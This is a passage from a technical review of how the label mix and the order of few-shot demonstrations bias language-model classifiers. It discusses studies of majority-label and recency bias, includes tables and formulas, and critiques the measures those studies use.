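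Shuffling has a weakness too, because the more common label is more likely to come last. If six of the eight demonstrations are complaints, a random order puts a complaint last three times out of four, and with seven complaints it does so seven times out of eight. A model that simply repeated the last label would therefore predict more complaints in direct proportion to their share of the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), which tests a model that grades answers Yes or No, fixes the order within each set. This removes random variation, but it separates the effect of label frequency from that of the last label only if prompts with different mixes also end in the same label. The simplest remedy is to end half the prompts at each mix with a complaint and half with a question, and to plot the halves separately. This is impossible only for the two mixes in which all the demonstrations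 have the same label.

With three or more classes, there are too many label mixes to test them all, but a tester can vary one label's share at a time and split the rest evenly among the others. The tester should also compare prompts where a label is rare with prompts where it is absent, because several of the results below depend on that difference.

### GPT-3 with four demonstrations and with one

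Zhao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on SST-2, a film-review benchmark. They gave the model four demonstrations, varied the mix and order of their labels, and plotted how often it predicted Positive on a balanced set of reviews. The model heavily favored whichever label was more common in the prompt, but order could reverse this effect. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, the model predicted Negative nearly 90% of the time.

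Prompts with uneven label counts are common in practice. If a user picks four reviews at random from a large collection that is half positive and half negative, the chance of an even split is 37.5%. Half of all draws split three to one, and one in eight contains a single label.

The move from no demonstrations to one gives further evidence, since one demonstration always has a one-sided label mix. These are average accuracies over five random choices of demonstration:

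| Benchmark | GPT-3 2.7B, none | GPT-3 2.7B, one | GPT-3 175B, none | GPT-3 175B, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44.7% | 33.0% | 43.9% | 62.1% |
| DBpedia | 36.0% | 25.9% | 22.0% | 79.3% |
| TREC | 31.0% | 24.3% | 47.4% | 57.7% |
| CB | 44.6% | 33.8% | 30.4% | 50.9% |
| RTE | 44.8% | 49.6% | 57.8% | 62.9% |
| SST-2 | 57.2% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 93.3% |

The small model got worse on four of the six benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drops to the model's tendency to repeat the one label in the prompt. (Their text lists SST-2 among the four, but their table shows a rise there and a fall on CB.) They don't report how often the model repeated the label, but the accuracies limit how often it could have. If it had always repeated the label, it would have scored 25% on AG News and 7% on DBpedia. It scored 33.0% on AG News, so at most 92% of its predictions there were repeats. On DBpedia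 the limit is about 81%, so the model used other labels for at least about 19% of the texts.

Two other results give this explanation some support. When the team adjusted the class probabilities to offset label bias, one-demonstration accuracy on DBpedia rose from 25.9% to 61.6%, so the model had evidently kept much of its ability to tell the classes apart. The team also measured repetition directly on LAMA, a test of factual recall. GPT-3 2.7B gave one of the four answers in its prompt 50.2% of the time, about twice as often as one of those answers was correct.

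The large model improved on all six benchmarks, but it may still have majority-label bias. A demonstration also shows the model the format and one valid answer, which may have raised accuracy more than repeating the demonstrated label lowered it. Overall accuracy can't separate the two effects.

### Eleven mixes and the RB@10 measure

Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic sweep of label frequencies in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*. They tested five open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on assistant conversations so that it would follow instructions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they used 50 demonstrations and raised the share labeled "yes" from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same on RTE with ten demonstrations. On COVID-5G, they used 28 demonstrations in 15 different label mixes.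 This dataset contains tweets about the conspiracy theory that 5G radiation causes COVID-19, divided equally into misinformation, counter-misinformation and irrelevant tweets.

They summarise each sweep with a measure called RB@10, short for robustness boundary. It is the fraction of label mixes whose score comes within 10 points of the model's best score on that dataset:

$$\text{RB@10} = \frac{\text{number of mixes } d \text{ with } F_d \ge F_{\max} - 0.10}{\text{number of mixes}}$$

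Here *F<sub>d</sub>* is the weighted F1 for mix *d*, the average of the class F1 scores weighted by how common each class is in the test set. The paper describes the margin as 10%, but its results for individual mixes fit only a margin of 10 points. Gupta and colleagues ran every sweep twice, once with demonstrations alone and once with an opening instruction that described the task and named the labels:

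| Model | BoolQ, without / with | RTE, without / with | COVID-5G, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 7B | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.47 |
| MPT 7B | 0.45 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.07 / 0.40 |
| OpenLlama 13B | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.20 / 0.27 |
| MPT 30B | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 0.47 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.55 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.53 |

(The paper prints 0.00 for MPT 7B on COVID-5G without the instruction. Zero is impossible, because the best mix always counts as within 10 points of itself, and the individual results give 1 in 15.)

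The instruction helped in all 15 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the earlier claim about GPT-3 is only partly true, and that models with a good instruction are little affected by most label mixes on two-class tasks.

That conclusion is probably too generous, because weighted F1 can stay high even when accuracy on one class drops sharply. Suppose a model gets 80% right on each of two equally common classes with its best mix, for a weighted F1 of 0.80. With another mix, accuracy rises to 100% on the first class and falls to 50% on the second. The model now predicts the first class three quarters of the time, but its weighted F1 is 0.73, so the mix still counts as robust under RB@10.

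About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets a weighted F1 of 0.47. OpenLlama 7B averages less than that, with 0.45 without the instruction and 0.44 with it. The models also had to answer from memory, because the team had removed the passages that normally come with the questions. A high RB@10 on BoolQ may therefore partly mean that a model was weak under every mix. The same problem appears on COVID-5G, where OpenLlama 7B and MPT 30B both have an RB@10 of 0.47 with the instruction, although their best weighted F1 scores were 0.40 and 0.75.

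On COVID-5G without the instruction, OpenLlama 7B scored 0.157, 0.161 and 0.184 on the three mixes that each contained only one label. If a model gives the same answer to every text, and that answer is right for a share *p* of them, its weighted F1 is 2*p*²/(1 + *p*). Solving for *p* gives shares of 32%, 33% and 35%, which add up to 100%, as the three class shares should. The model therefore very probably repeated the only label in its prompt for practically every tweet.

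Of the 15 label mixes tested on COVID-5G, three contained one label, nine contained two and three contained all three. In nine of the ten sweeps (five models, with and without the instruction), every mix with all three labels came within 10 points of the best score. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower robustness on this dataset to its having more than two classes, but missing labels could explain much of it. The three complete mixes were also fairly even, with no label above 50%, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of missing labels from that of imbalance.

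An instruction can partly make up for a label missing from the demonstrations. With demonstrations split evenly between misinformation and counter-misinformation, MPT 30B scored 0.444 without the instruction and 0.651 with it. A classifier that never answers "irrelevant" can't score above about 0.57 on this test set, so the model must have used that label even though it appeared only in the instruction.

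### The test on 197 tasks

Reif and Schwartz tested the effect of label mix on far more tasks, the 197 two-class tasks in their collection. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, with the two labels split 4–4, 5–3, 6–2, 7–1 or 8–0. For each task they wrote two prompts per split, one favouring each label, or two different prompts when the split was even. They ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B.

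On average, RSD, BiasScore and F1 hardly changed until one label had at most one demonstration. Predictions then became more skewed and performance fell, though less so for the instruction-tuned models. Because the test was broad, it is good evidence that a split of five to three or six to two does not usually ruin a classifier.

It is weaker evidence that such a split has no effect on predictions. RSD and BiasScore measure the size of a skew and ignore its direction, and most models have a skew already when the demonstrations are balanced. Adding examples of the favoured label makes that skew worse, while adding examples of the other label can cancel it. An invented case shows what averaging then does:

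| Demonstrations | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | RSD | Texts labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A, 2 B | 95% | 40% | 0.41 | 78% |
| 4 A, 4 B | 85% | 55% | 0.21 | 65% |
| 2 A, 6 B | 72% | 70% | 0.01 | 51% |

The two uneven prompts have an average RSD of 0.21, the same as the balanced prompt, so a plot of average RSD against imbalance would be flat. Yet switching between the two uneven prompts changes accuracy on B by 30 points and the share of texts labelled A by 27 points. Reif and Schwartz's averages can't rule out shifts of this kind, which would show up if predicted-class share were plotted separately for each direction of imbalance. Averaging over 197 tasks can also hide a strong effect on a few of them, which matters to a classifier's user, who has only one task.

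### Counting the examples of the rarest label

With four demonstrations and two classes, any uneven mix leaves one label with a single example or none. All the unbalanced SST-2 prompts from 2021 therefore fall in the range where Reif and Schwartz also saw an effect. The one-demonstration prompts are even more extreme, leaving 13 of the 14 DBpedia classes with no example. The studies mostly agree about severe imbalance, but there are no GPT-3 results for mild imbalance to compare with the later tests.

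Results from newer models fit this reading. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models from the Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight demonstrations of a simple task, such as deciding whether a phrase like "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. Liu measured accuracy only on the class that was losing examples, which is the right choice for finding a one-sided bias. With balanced labels, the models got 51% to 86% of the dog phrases right. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", none got more than 12% right; four of the six got almost every one wrong, and a fifth got 1% right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86% with balanced labels to 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

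Four-way tasks gave the same result. Without demonstrations, three of the models sorted descriptions into dog, cat, bird and fish with at least 80% accuracy. Eight demonstrations that shared one wrong label reduced this to 0%. In a milder test, the demonstrations used every label except "dog". Accuracy on dogs was 44% for Llama-3.2-1B and 46% for Qwen3-8B, but 1% for Pythia-1B. These are toy tasks with about ten test items per class, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a real classifier would perform, but the collapse is too large and consistent to be explained by small samples.

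Imbalance in the pool of available demonstrations can reduce accuracy in a similar way. In *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made some classes in the pool up to 100 times as common as others and kept the test set balanced. On AG News with OPT-6.7B, an older open model, World and Sports were the common classes and Business and Tech the rare ones, and accuracy fell mainly on the rare ones. If both common classes are 100 times as frequent as both rare ones, eight random draws have a 92% chance of including no Business or Tech item. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to each test text did not solve the problem, as accuracy over four classification benchmarks still fell from 49.9% to 39.6%.

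Model size only partly explains how much label frequencies shift predictions. GPT-3 175B did better with a single demonstration where the 2.7B version did worse, and Gupta and colleagues report that larger models are more robust. But their models come from three families with different training data. Within one family, OpenLlama 13B had a higher RB@10 than OpenLlama 7B on the two-class tasks but a lower one on COVID-5G (0.27 compared with 0.47, with the instruction). Gupta and colleagues also found that removing the instruction hurt the larger models most. In Liu's experiments, Qwen3-8B, the largest model, had the widest gap between balanced and one-sided prompts, largely because it did best with balanced labels.

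Instructions and instruction tuning seem to matter more, but they also protect only partially. Liu found that two instruction-tuned models still lost 52 to 87 points when given one-sided prompts in plain text. Putting the same demonstrations into the chat format used in training cut the loss to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In its own chat format, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unexpectedly did better with the one-sided prompts, so the format is not a reliable fix.

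None of these studies separates the effect of a label's number of examples from the effect of its share of the prompt. Comparing labels with one example in four, one in eight and four in 32 would show whether adding more majority examples is harmful when every class already has a few. No one seems to have published a full sweep of label frequencies on the largest commercial models of 2026, so users of those models have to run the test themselves.

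### Should the prompt match the real class frequencies?

If 5% of emails report an injury, should 5% of the demonstrations? The case for matching rests on Bayes' rule. For two classes A and B, the odds that a text *x* belongs to A are the evidence in the text multiplied by the odds before reading it:

$$\frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)} \times \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

Suppose the wording of an email is four times as likely in an injury report as in any other email. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the email is an injury report is about 17% if 5% of all emails are injury reports, and 80% if half are. If the true share is 5%, a model that treated a balanced prompt as a sample of the real mail would therefore report far too many injuries. Gao and colleagues use the same rule to explain why uneven demonstrations hurt on a balanced test set. They assume that real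 test data are usually balanced, which is truer of benchmarks than of inboxes. Where the real classes are uneven, their argument supports using an uneven prompt.

Language models treat frequencies in the prompt as evidence in at least one simple case. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked open models to predict a biased coin. Telling a base model how often the coin landed on heads had little effect, and it still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Listing flips worked much better. Three flips helped noticeably, and as the list grew, predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that recent flips counted for more. By analogy, a sentence such as "5% of these emails report an injury" may shift predictions less than the mix of labels in the examples, at least in base models. But coin flips have no text, so the experiment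 can't show how a model weighs frequency against content.

*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) reports the most direct comparison on a real task. The models had to find posts that amount to criminal defamation under German law, which made up about 13% of a set of 3,263 tweets. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, either split evenly between defamatory and other posts or in the real proportions, with about one defamatory post in eight. The figures below are averages over three orderings of the demonstrations, and recall and precision are for the defamatory class.

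| Model | Recall, even / real | Precision, even / real | Macro-F1, even / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.80 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.19 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.66 |

Using real label proportions in the demonstrations, instead of balanced ones, raised precision and macro-F1 but lowered recall for all four models. Qwen3.5 9B gained one point in macro-F1 but lost more than half the defamatory posts it had been finding. The change might still be worthwhile for EuroLLM 22B, which flagged more than half of all posts with balanced demonstrations, making it useless as a filter. Gemma-4 26B, the best of the four, changed least, as we would expect if it relies more on the text.

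Gnadt and colleagues prefer balanced demonstrations for their purpose, picking out posts for a person to review. They entered two versions of the Gemma-4 26B classifier in a competition with 577 new tweets. The version with real proportions and the defamatory demonstration first had scored better in development, but in the competition it scored slightly lower than the balanced one, at 0.70 against 0.72. With only about 75 defamatory posts in a set of that size, the difference could easily be chance. They tested GPT-5.5 only with balanced demonstrations or none, so how the label mix affects it remains unknown.

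One argument against matching is that a short prompt can't represent a rare class accurately. At a true rate of 13%, eight demonstrations drawn at random contain no example of the rare class a third of the time, and at 5% they contain none two thirds of the time. Models collapse on such prompts, and the Bayesian argument no longer describes their behavior. Under a uniform prior, eight identical labels imply a 90% chance that the next label matches. Those odds should not outweigh a phrase that plainly describes a dog, but Liu's models behaved as if the other answer did not exist. Liu notes that a Bayesian could still explain this, since eight identical labels are also evidence that the task is to give the same answer every time. Under either explanation, a user who leaves out a rare class to show that it is rare risks a model that never predicts it.

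Some errors are also worse than others. The email with a 17% chance of reporting an injury should go to a person if missing an injury is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is for most manufacturers. Matching the real frequencies helps overall accuracy, which may not be what the user cares about.

*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) recommends balancing the classes as a general rule, after finding that accuracy in predicting how Americans travel swung with the class mix of the examples. That advice suits a short prompt, where the model needs a few examples of each class to learn what it looks like. A user who has the class probabilities can then adjust them to the real frequencies without giving up any demonstrations. In a longer prompt, it is easier to match the real frequencies and still show enough examples of each class. With 200 demonstrations,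 a class that makes up 5% of real inputs would still have ten examples, but the longest prompts in the sweeps described here had 50 demonstrations.

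## Testing how the order of demonstrations shifts predictions

The same demonstrations, with the same label mix, can be presented in different orders. Testers can check for recency bias, where the model favours the label of the last demonstration, and for order sensitivity, where rearranging the demonstrations changes the results in any way. A model can be very sensitive to order without favouring the last label. Many published experiments measure only order sensitivity, so the evidence that order matters is much broader than the evidence for recency bias.

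### One set of runs for both tests

Take the manufacturer's email classifier again, now with two questions (Q) and two complaints (C) as demonstrations. Their 24 orders fall into six label patterns of four orders each, since swapping two emails of the same class leaves the sequence of labels unchanged. The tester runs all 24 prompts on the same test set, half questions and half complaints, and records the share of emails that the model labels Complaint. These are invented results for two models, with the average for each pattern and, in brackets, the lowest and highest of its four orders:

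| Label pattern | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| QQCC | 68% (66–70) | 57% (44–70) |
| QCQC | 62% (60–64) | 44% (31–57) |
| CQQC | 58% (56–60) | 52% (39–65) |
| QCCQ | 42% (40–44) | 45% (32–58) |
| CQCQ | 38% (36–40) | 47% (34–60) |
| CCQQ | 32% (30–34) | 55% (42–68) |

Model 1 has a recency bias. Among the patterns that begin with Q, it labels 65% of emails as Complaint when the last label is C and 42% when it is Q. Among those that begin with C, the figures are 58% and 35%. The comparison should hold the first label fixed because two of the three patterns that end in C begin with Q. Otherwise, a model biased toward both the first and last labels would appear to have a weaker recency bias than it does.

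Model 2 covers almost the same range, but its swings occur within the patterns, where the sequence of labels never changes. They must depend on which email stands where. If *s<sub>go</sub>* is the Complaint share for order *o* of pattern *g*, the total variation splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{g,o}(s_{go}-\bar{s})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{g}(\bar{s}_g-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{between patterns}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{24}\sum_{g,o}(s_{go}-\bar{s}_g)^2}_{\text{within patterns}}$$

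The part between patterns is the most that label position, and therefore recency, could explain in these runs. It is about 99% of the total for model 1 and about 21% for model 2. If label position had no effect, the pattern averages would still differ by chance, and the part between patterns would average 5/23 of the total, or 22%. Model 2's 21% is therefore not evidence of even a small recency bias.

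Accuracy alone can hide the effect of reordering. A model that labels every email Complaint under one order and every email Question under another scores 50% both times, although every prediction has changed. The share of predictions for each class shows the direction of the change, and the flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted class changes, shows its size. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should also repeat one prompt unchanged to see how many flips occur without reordering.

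Longer prompts have too many possible orders to test them all. Eight demonstrations, four per class, have 70 label patterns with 576 orders each. One can test for recency bias with few runs by swapping the last demonstration with the closest earlier one from the other class, keeping the rest in place, and repeating this for several sets of demonstrations.

### GPT-3 and the last label

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four film reviews from SST-2 and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every order of each set. Rearranging the same four reviews could move accuracy from near chance (54.3%) to near that of the best systems of the time (93.4%). The order could affect accuracy as much as the choice of reviews, or more.

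Label position accounted for at least part of this. With two positive reviews followed by two negative ones (PPNN), the model heavily favoured Negative. The PPPN prompts are stronger evidence, because the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time even though most of the examples were positive. A bias this strong also limits accuracy. If half the test reviews are positive, a model that answers Negative 90% of the time gets at least 40% of its answers wrong.

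A similar tendency appeared on LAMA, the test of factual recall. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 repeated the answer from each of four demonstrations more often than that answer was correct. The gap was 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the first two demonstrations, and 14.3 and 16.1 for the last two. The four repetition rates add up to 97%, but only about half of the model's answers repeated one from a demonstration, so the same answer probably often appeared in several demonstrations. This makes the effects of position and frequency harder to separate than in the sentiment result.

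### Good orders do not carry over between models

Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orders of one set of four SST-2 reviews, two per class, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. In most of the failures, the model gave far too many test reviews the same label, so a bad order usually lowers accuracy by biasing the model toward one class. This bias doesn't explain all of the variation, because accuracy still differed a lot between orders after the team adjusted the probabilities to offset it.

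An order that works well for one model can work poorly for a different size of the same model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

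That figure has become a standard illustration of how unpredictable order effects are, but it's weaker evidence than the 37-point drop within GPT-2. With 24 orders, chance alone can move a rank correlation by about 0.4 in either direction. The largest model's accuracy on SST-2 also hardly varied, so its ranking of the orders may rest on a handful of reviews. These are mean accuracies from Lu and colleagues' wider test, with standard deviations in brackets:

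| Benchmark | Always the most common class | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 78.0% (10.7) | 93.9% (0.6) |
| TREC | 18.8% | 55.3% (4.4) | 72.1% (2.7) |
| Subj | 50.0% | 49.1% (2.9) | 71.2% (7.3) |
| RTE | 52.7% | 48.6% (1.9) | 70.8% (2.8) |
| CB | 51.8% | 50.4% (0.7) | 75.1% (5.1) |

(Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The runs used several sets of demonstrations as well as different orders, so the spread does not come from order alone.)

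On SST-2, the large model's accuracy varies far less with demonstration order than the small model's. On Subj, RTE and CB it varies more, but the small model's average accuracy on those tasks was no better than always choosing the most common class. A model at that level can change its predictions completely while its accuracy stays the same, so a low spread in accuracy is a sign of robustness only if the accuracy itself is good.

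Lu and colleagues then ranked the six label patterns in the same way and again found no agreement between models. This is evidence that recency alone does not explain order effects. If order mattered only because models are biased toward the last label, and the models were otherwise alike, the same patterns would do well in all of them.

The result is still compatible with every model having a recency bias, because recency determines which class gains, and whether that helps depends on the model's other biases. Suppose model A labels 65% of reviews Positive on average, model B labels 35% Positive, and the last label shifts either model by 15 points. Ending on a negative review lowers A to an even 50% and B to 20%, while ending on a positive one raises A to 80% and B to 50%. The two models then have the same recency bias but opposite rankings of the patterns. Comparing the share of Positive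 predictions under each pattern, instead of accuracy, would separate the two explanations. Also, with only six patterns to rank, the correlation between two rankings has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Someone building a classifier can't safely copy a label pattern from one model to another, and needs to test the order of demonstrations again after any change of model, even to another size in the same family.

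### The last label in later models

*Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models* (Mina, Ruiz-Fernández et al., 2025) is the most direct follow-up on recency. It covers ten models with 1.3 to 7.1 billion parameters from the FLOR, BLOOM and Mistral families. Its main recency experiment used multiple-choice science questions without demonstrations, so recency there meant a preference for the last answer option. The experiment found no such preference, but this doesn't contradict the GPT-3 result because the experiment didn't test the effect of the last label in a few-shot prompt.

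Mina and colleagues tested the effect of order as part of their study of majority-label bias. They gave the models SST-2 prompts with four demonstrations in uneven mixes, such as three negative reviews and one positive. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure how strongly predictions depended on the majority label and, within each kind of mix, on the label of the last demonstration.

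| Model | Majority label | Last label, mostly negative prompts | Last label, mostly positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOR 1.3B | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| FLOR 6.3B | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.02 | 0.01 | not significant |

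The team's plots show the direction of the effect, which V does not indicate. A lone positive review reduced the share of Negative predictions more when it came last than when it came first, as expected from recency bias, and the same held with the labels reversed.

If the odd label out comes last in a quarter of the prompts and the model splits its answers evenly between the classes, a V of 0.36 means roughly that the last label moves the share of predictions by 40 points, and a V of 0.03 means about three or four points. FLOR 1.3B therefore behaved much like GPT-3 2.7B, while Mistral's predictions barely changed. Mistral was also the most accurate, at 90% or more on these prompts compared with 66% to 79% for the others, which left little room for any bias.

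The majority label had a larger V than the last label in most models, though not in BLOOM 1.7B. Instruction tuning made BLOOM less sensitive to the last label but more sensitive to the majority label, so the two biases don't necessarily rise and fall together.

Mina and colleagues also tried a harder version, which added a neutral class and put a neutral demonstration in the middle of the prompt. For FLOR 1.3B, the V for the last label fell from 0.36 to 0.03 in mostly negative prompts, while the V for the majority label rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The drop suggests that recency bias can be fragile, but the reason for it is unclear because the new version changed the number of classes, the prompt length and the spacing of the other labels at once.

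### Order compared with the choice of demonstrations

People who write few-shot prompts usually spend more effort on which examples to include than on how to arrange them. Li and colleagues tested whether that makes sense. For each task they ran every one of ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders, on 500 test items. If *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the accuracy of set *i* in order *j*, with *M* sets and *P* orders, then

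$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\operatorname{std}_{j}(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\operatorname{std}_{i}(a_{ij}).$$

Order sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across different orders of the same examples, averaged over sets of examples. Selection sensitivity is measured with the order fixed and the set varied. Across 15 models, order sensitivity averaged 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225, or about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. These averages include tasks such as maths problems, where the model writes out a solution. On the five benchmarks with a fixed set of answers, the two figures are closer still, at about 2.3 and 2.5 points. Choosing examples carefully but ordering them arbitrarily therefore addresses only about half of the problem.

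Li and colleagues sorted each set of demonstrations by label before reordering it. If every set has two demonstrations per class, as their numbers imply, a given reordering always puts the same labels in the same positions. Any effect of label position therefore counts toward order sensitivity and not selection sensitivity. This division is sensible, but someone who swaps in new examples without keeping the label pattern will see the effects of example selection and label position together.

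Order sensitivity also varied widely between models and tasks, which the averages don't show. On DBpedia, it was 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma-2 9B, a model of similar size. Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model in the study, stayed below one point on four of the five benchmarks but reached 5.3 on MMLU. Larger models were generally less sensitive to order, but neither of these exceptions could have been predicted from model size.

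An order sensitivity near one point may be mostly noise from the finite test set. Suppose two orders are equally accurate in the long run, but on 10% of 500 test texts, one order gives the right label and the other gives a wrong one. Chance alone would then produce an order sensitivity of about one point. The order would still change the predictions for those texts, which matters to people whose emails are being classified.

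GPT-5 nano was one of only two models whose accuracy varied more with the order of examples (2.3 points) than with the choice of examples (2.0 points). Llama 3.1 8B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied more with order in absolute terms, so Li and colleagues' description of GPT-5 nano as the most sensitive to ordering is true only relative to its sensitivity to selection. Its variation with order was concentrated in two topic-classification tasks, DBpedia (6.1 points) and AG News (3.8 points), and was 1.3 points or less on the other three benchmarks with fixed answers. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether recency bias was involved.

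Li and colleagues also tested whether the best order for one set of maths problems, GSM8K, would work for another, MATH. It gave an average score of 14.5% on MATH, compared with 14.8% for a typical order. The transfer was unlikely to work because the orders were rearrangements of an alphabetical list of problems, so moving the third item to first place moves unrelated problems in the two sets.

### Ten models tested in June 2026

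*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test of commercial models. An ordinal classifier sorts texts into ranked classes, here the five SST-5 classes from very negative to very positive. Each prompt had 25 demonstrations, five per class. The team arranged them at random, from the most negative class to the most positive, and in the reverse order. The table shows how many of 200 test sentences changed class in any of these arrangements, and how many changed when the team reversed the numbers representing the classes. The last column comes from running the same prompt twice with some randomness in the model's choice of words.

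| Model | Demonstrations reordered | Label numbers reversed | Same prompt run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 17.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0% | 16.5% | 13.0% |
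| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

Models newer than the small ones of 2021 are still sensitive to order. But the first column overstates this sensitivity, because a sentence counts as changed if any one of several arrangements changes its predicted label. If three reorderings each independently changed the predictions for 9% of the sentences, about 25% would count as changed. Comparing the first two columns therefore can't show whether a model is more sensitive to the order of demonstrations or to the numbering of labels.

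Wang and colleagues produced these two columns with the randomness switched off and attribute every change to the prompt. Even then, hosted models can return different answers to the same prompt, so some flips may be unrelated to order. A five-step scale also creates many borderline cases. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, merging the five classes into two lowered the flip rate by 47 points between random and ascending order, and by 36 points between random and descending order. Sorting emails into two clear classes should therefore produce far fewer flips than the table shows.

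Flip rates measure how often predictions change but not in which direction, so they don't show whether these models favour the last label. The design could have tested this by comparing the ascending and descending orders. The ascending prompt ends with five very positive sentences and the descending prompt with five very negative ones, so a model with recency bias would give more positive answers with the ascending prompt. Publishing the share of predictions in each class for both orders would give the first recency measurement for most of these models.

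### Whether longer prompts make order matter less

Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations did not reliably reduce the variation between orders in GPT-2, and sometimes increased it. Order seems to matter less for newer models with longer prompts, at least in classification. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts of up to 128 demonstrations, shuffling the same demonstrations into five random orders. On classification tasks, including TREC and a many-class set of banking queries, accuracy varied little between orders, which agrees with earlier reports that the effect of order shrinks as prompts grow. On maths and other reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations included worked solutions, the variation increased instead. Five orders give only a rough estimate of this variation, since the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured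 one.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this. With Qwen3-8B, prompts with five demonstrations per class had more flips than prompts with one. The difference was 17 points when comparing random with ascending order, and 7 points when comparing random with descending order.

Both results may well be right, because the two studies ordered the demonstrations differently. Chung and colleagues shuffled them randomly, which mixes the labels more evenly as the prompt grows. When four balanced demonstrations are shuffled, the last two share a label a third of the time. With 32, the last eight share a label only about once in 400 shuffles. Wang and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by class, so adding more made the run of one label at the end longer. If this explanation is correct, a long prompt protects against an unlucky shuffle but not against a sorted list. Sorted lists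 are easy to produce by accident, such as by pasting examples from a spreadsheet arranged by category.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) found that order had a small effect even with four demonstrations. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, they developed a method for estimating how much each demonstration contributes. To justify ignoring order, they rearranged the demonstrations in prompts for Qwen3-8B and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss, which they call relatively minor.

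An average loss is a weak test for label bias because it can stay the same when the model switches from favouring one class to favouring the other. If one order gives a loss of 0.10 on positive reviews and 0.30 on negative ones, and another order gives the reverse, the average is 0.20 both times. The result reasonably supports ignoring order when estimating what a demonstration contributes to overall performance, but it doesn't show that a user who cares about each class can ignore order.

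### The order in which the prompt lists the labels

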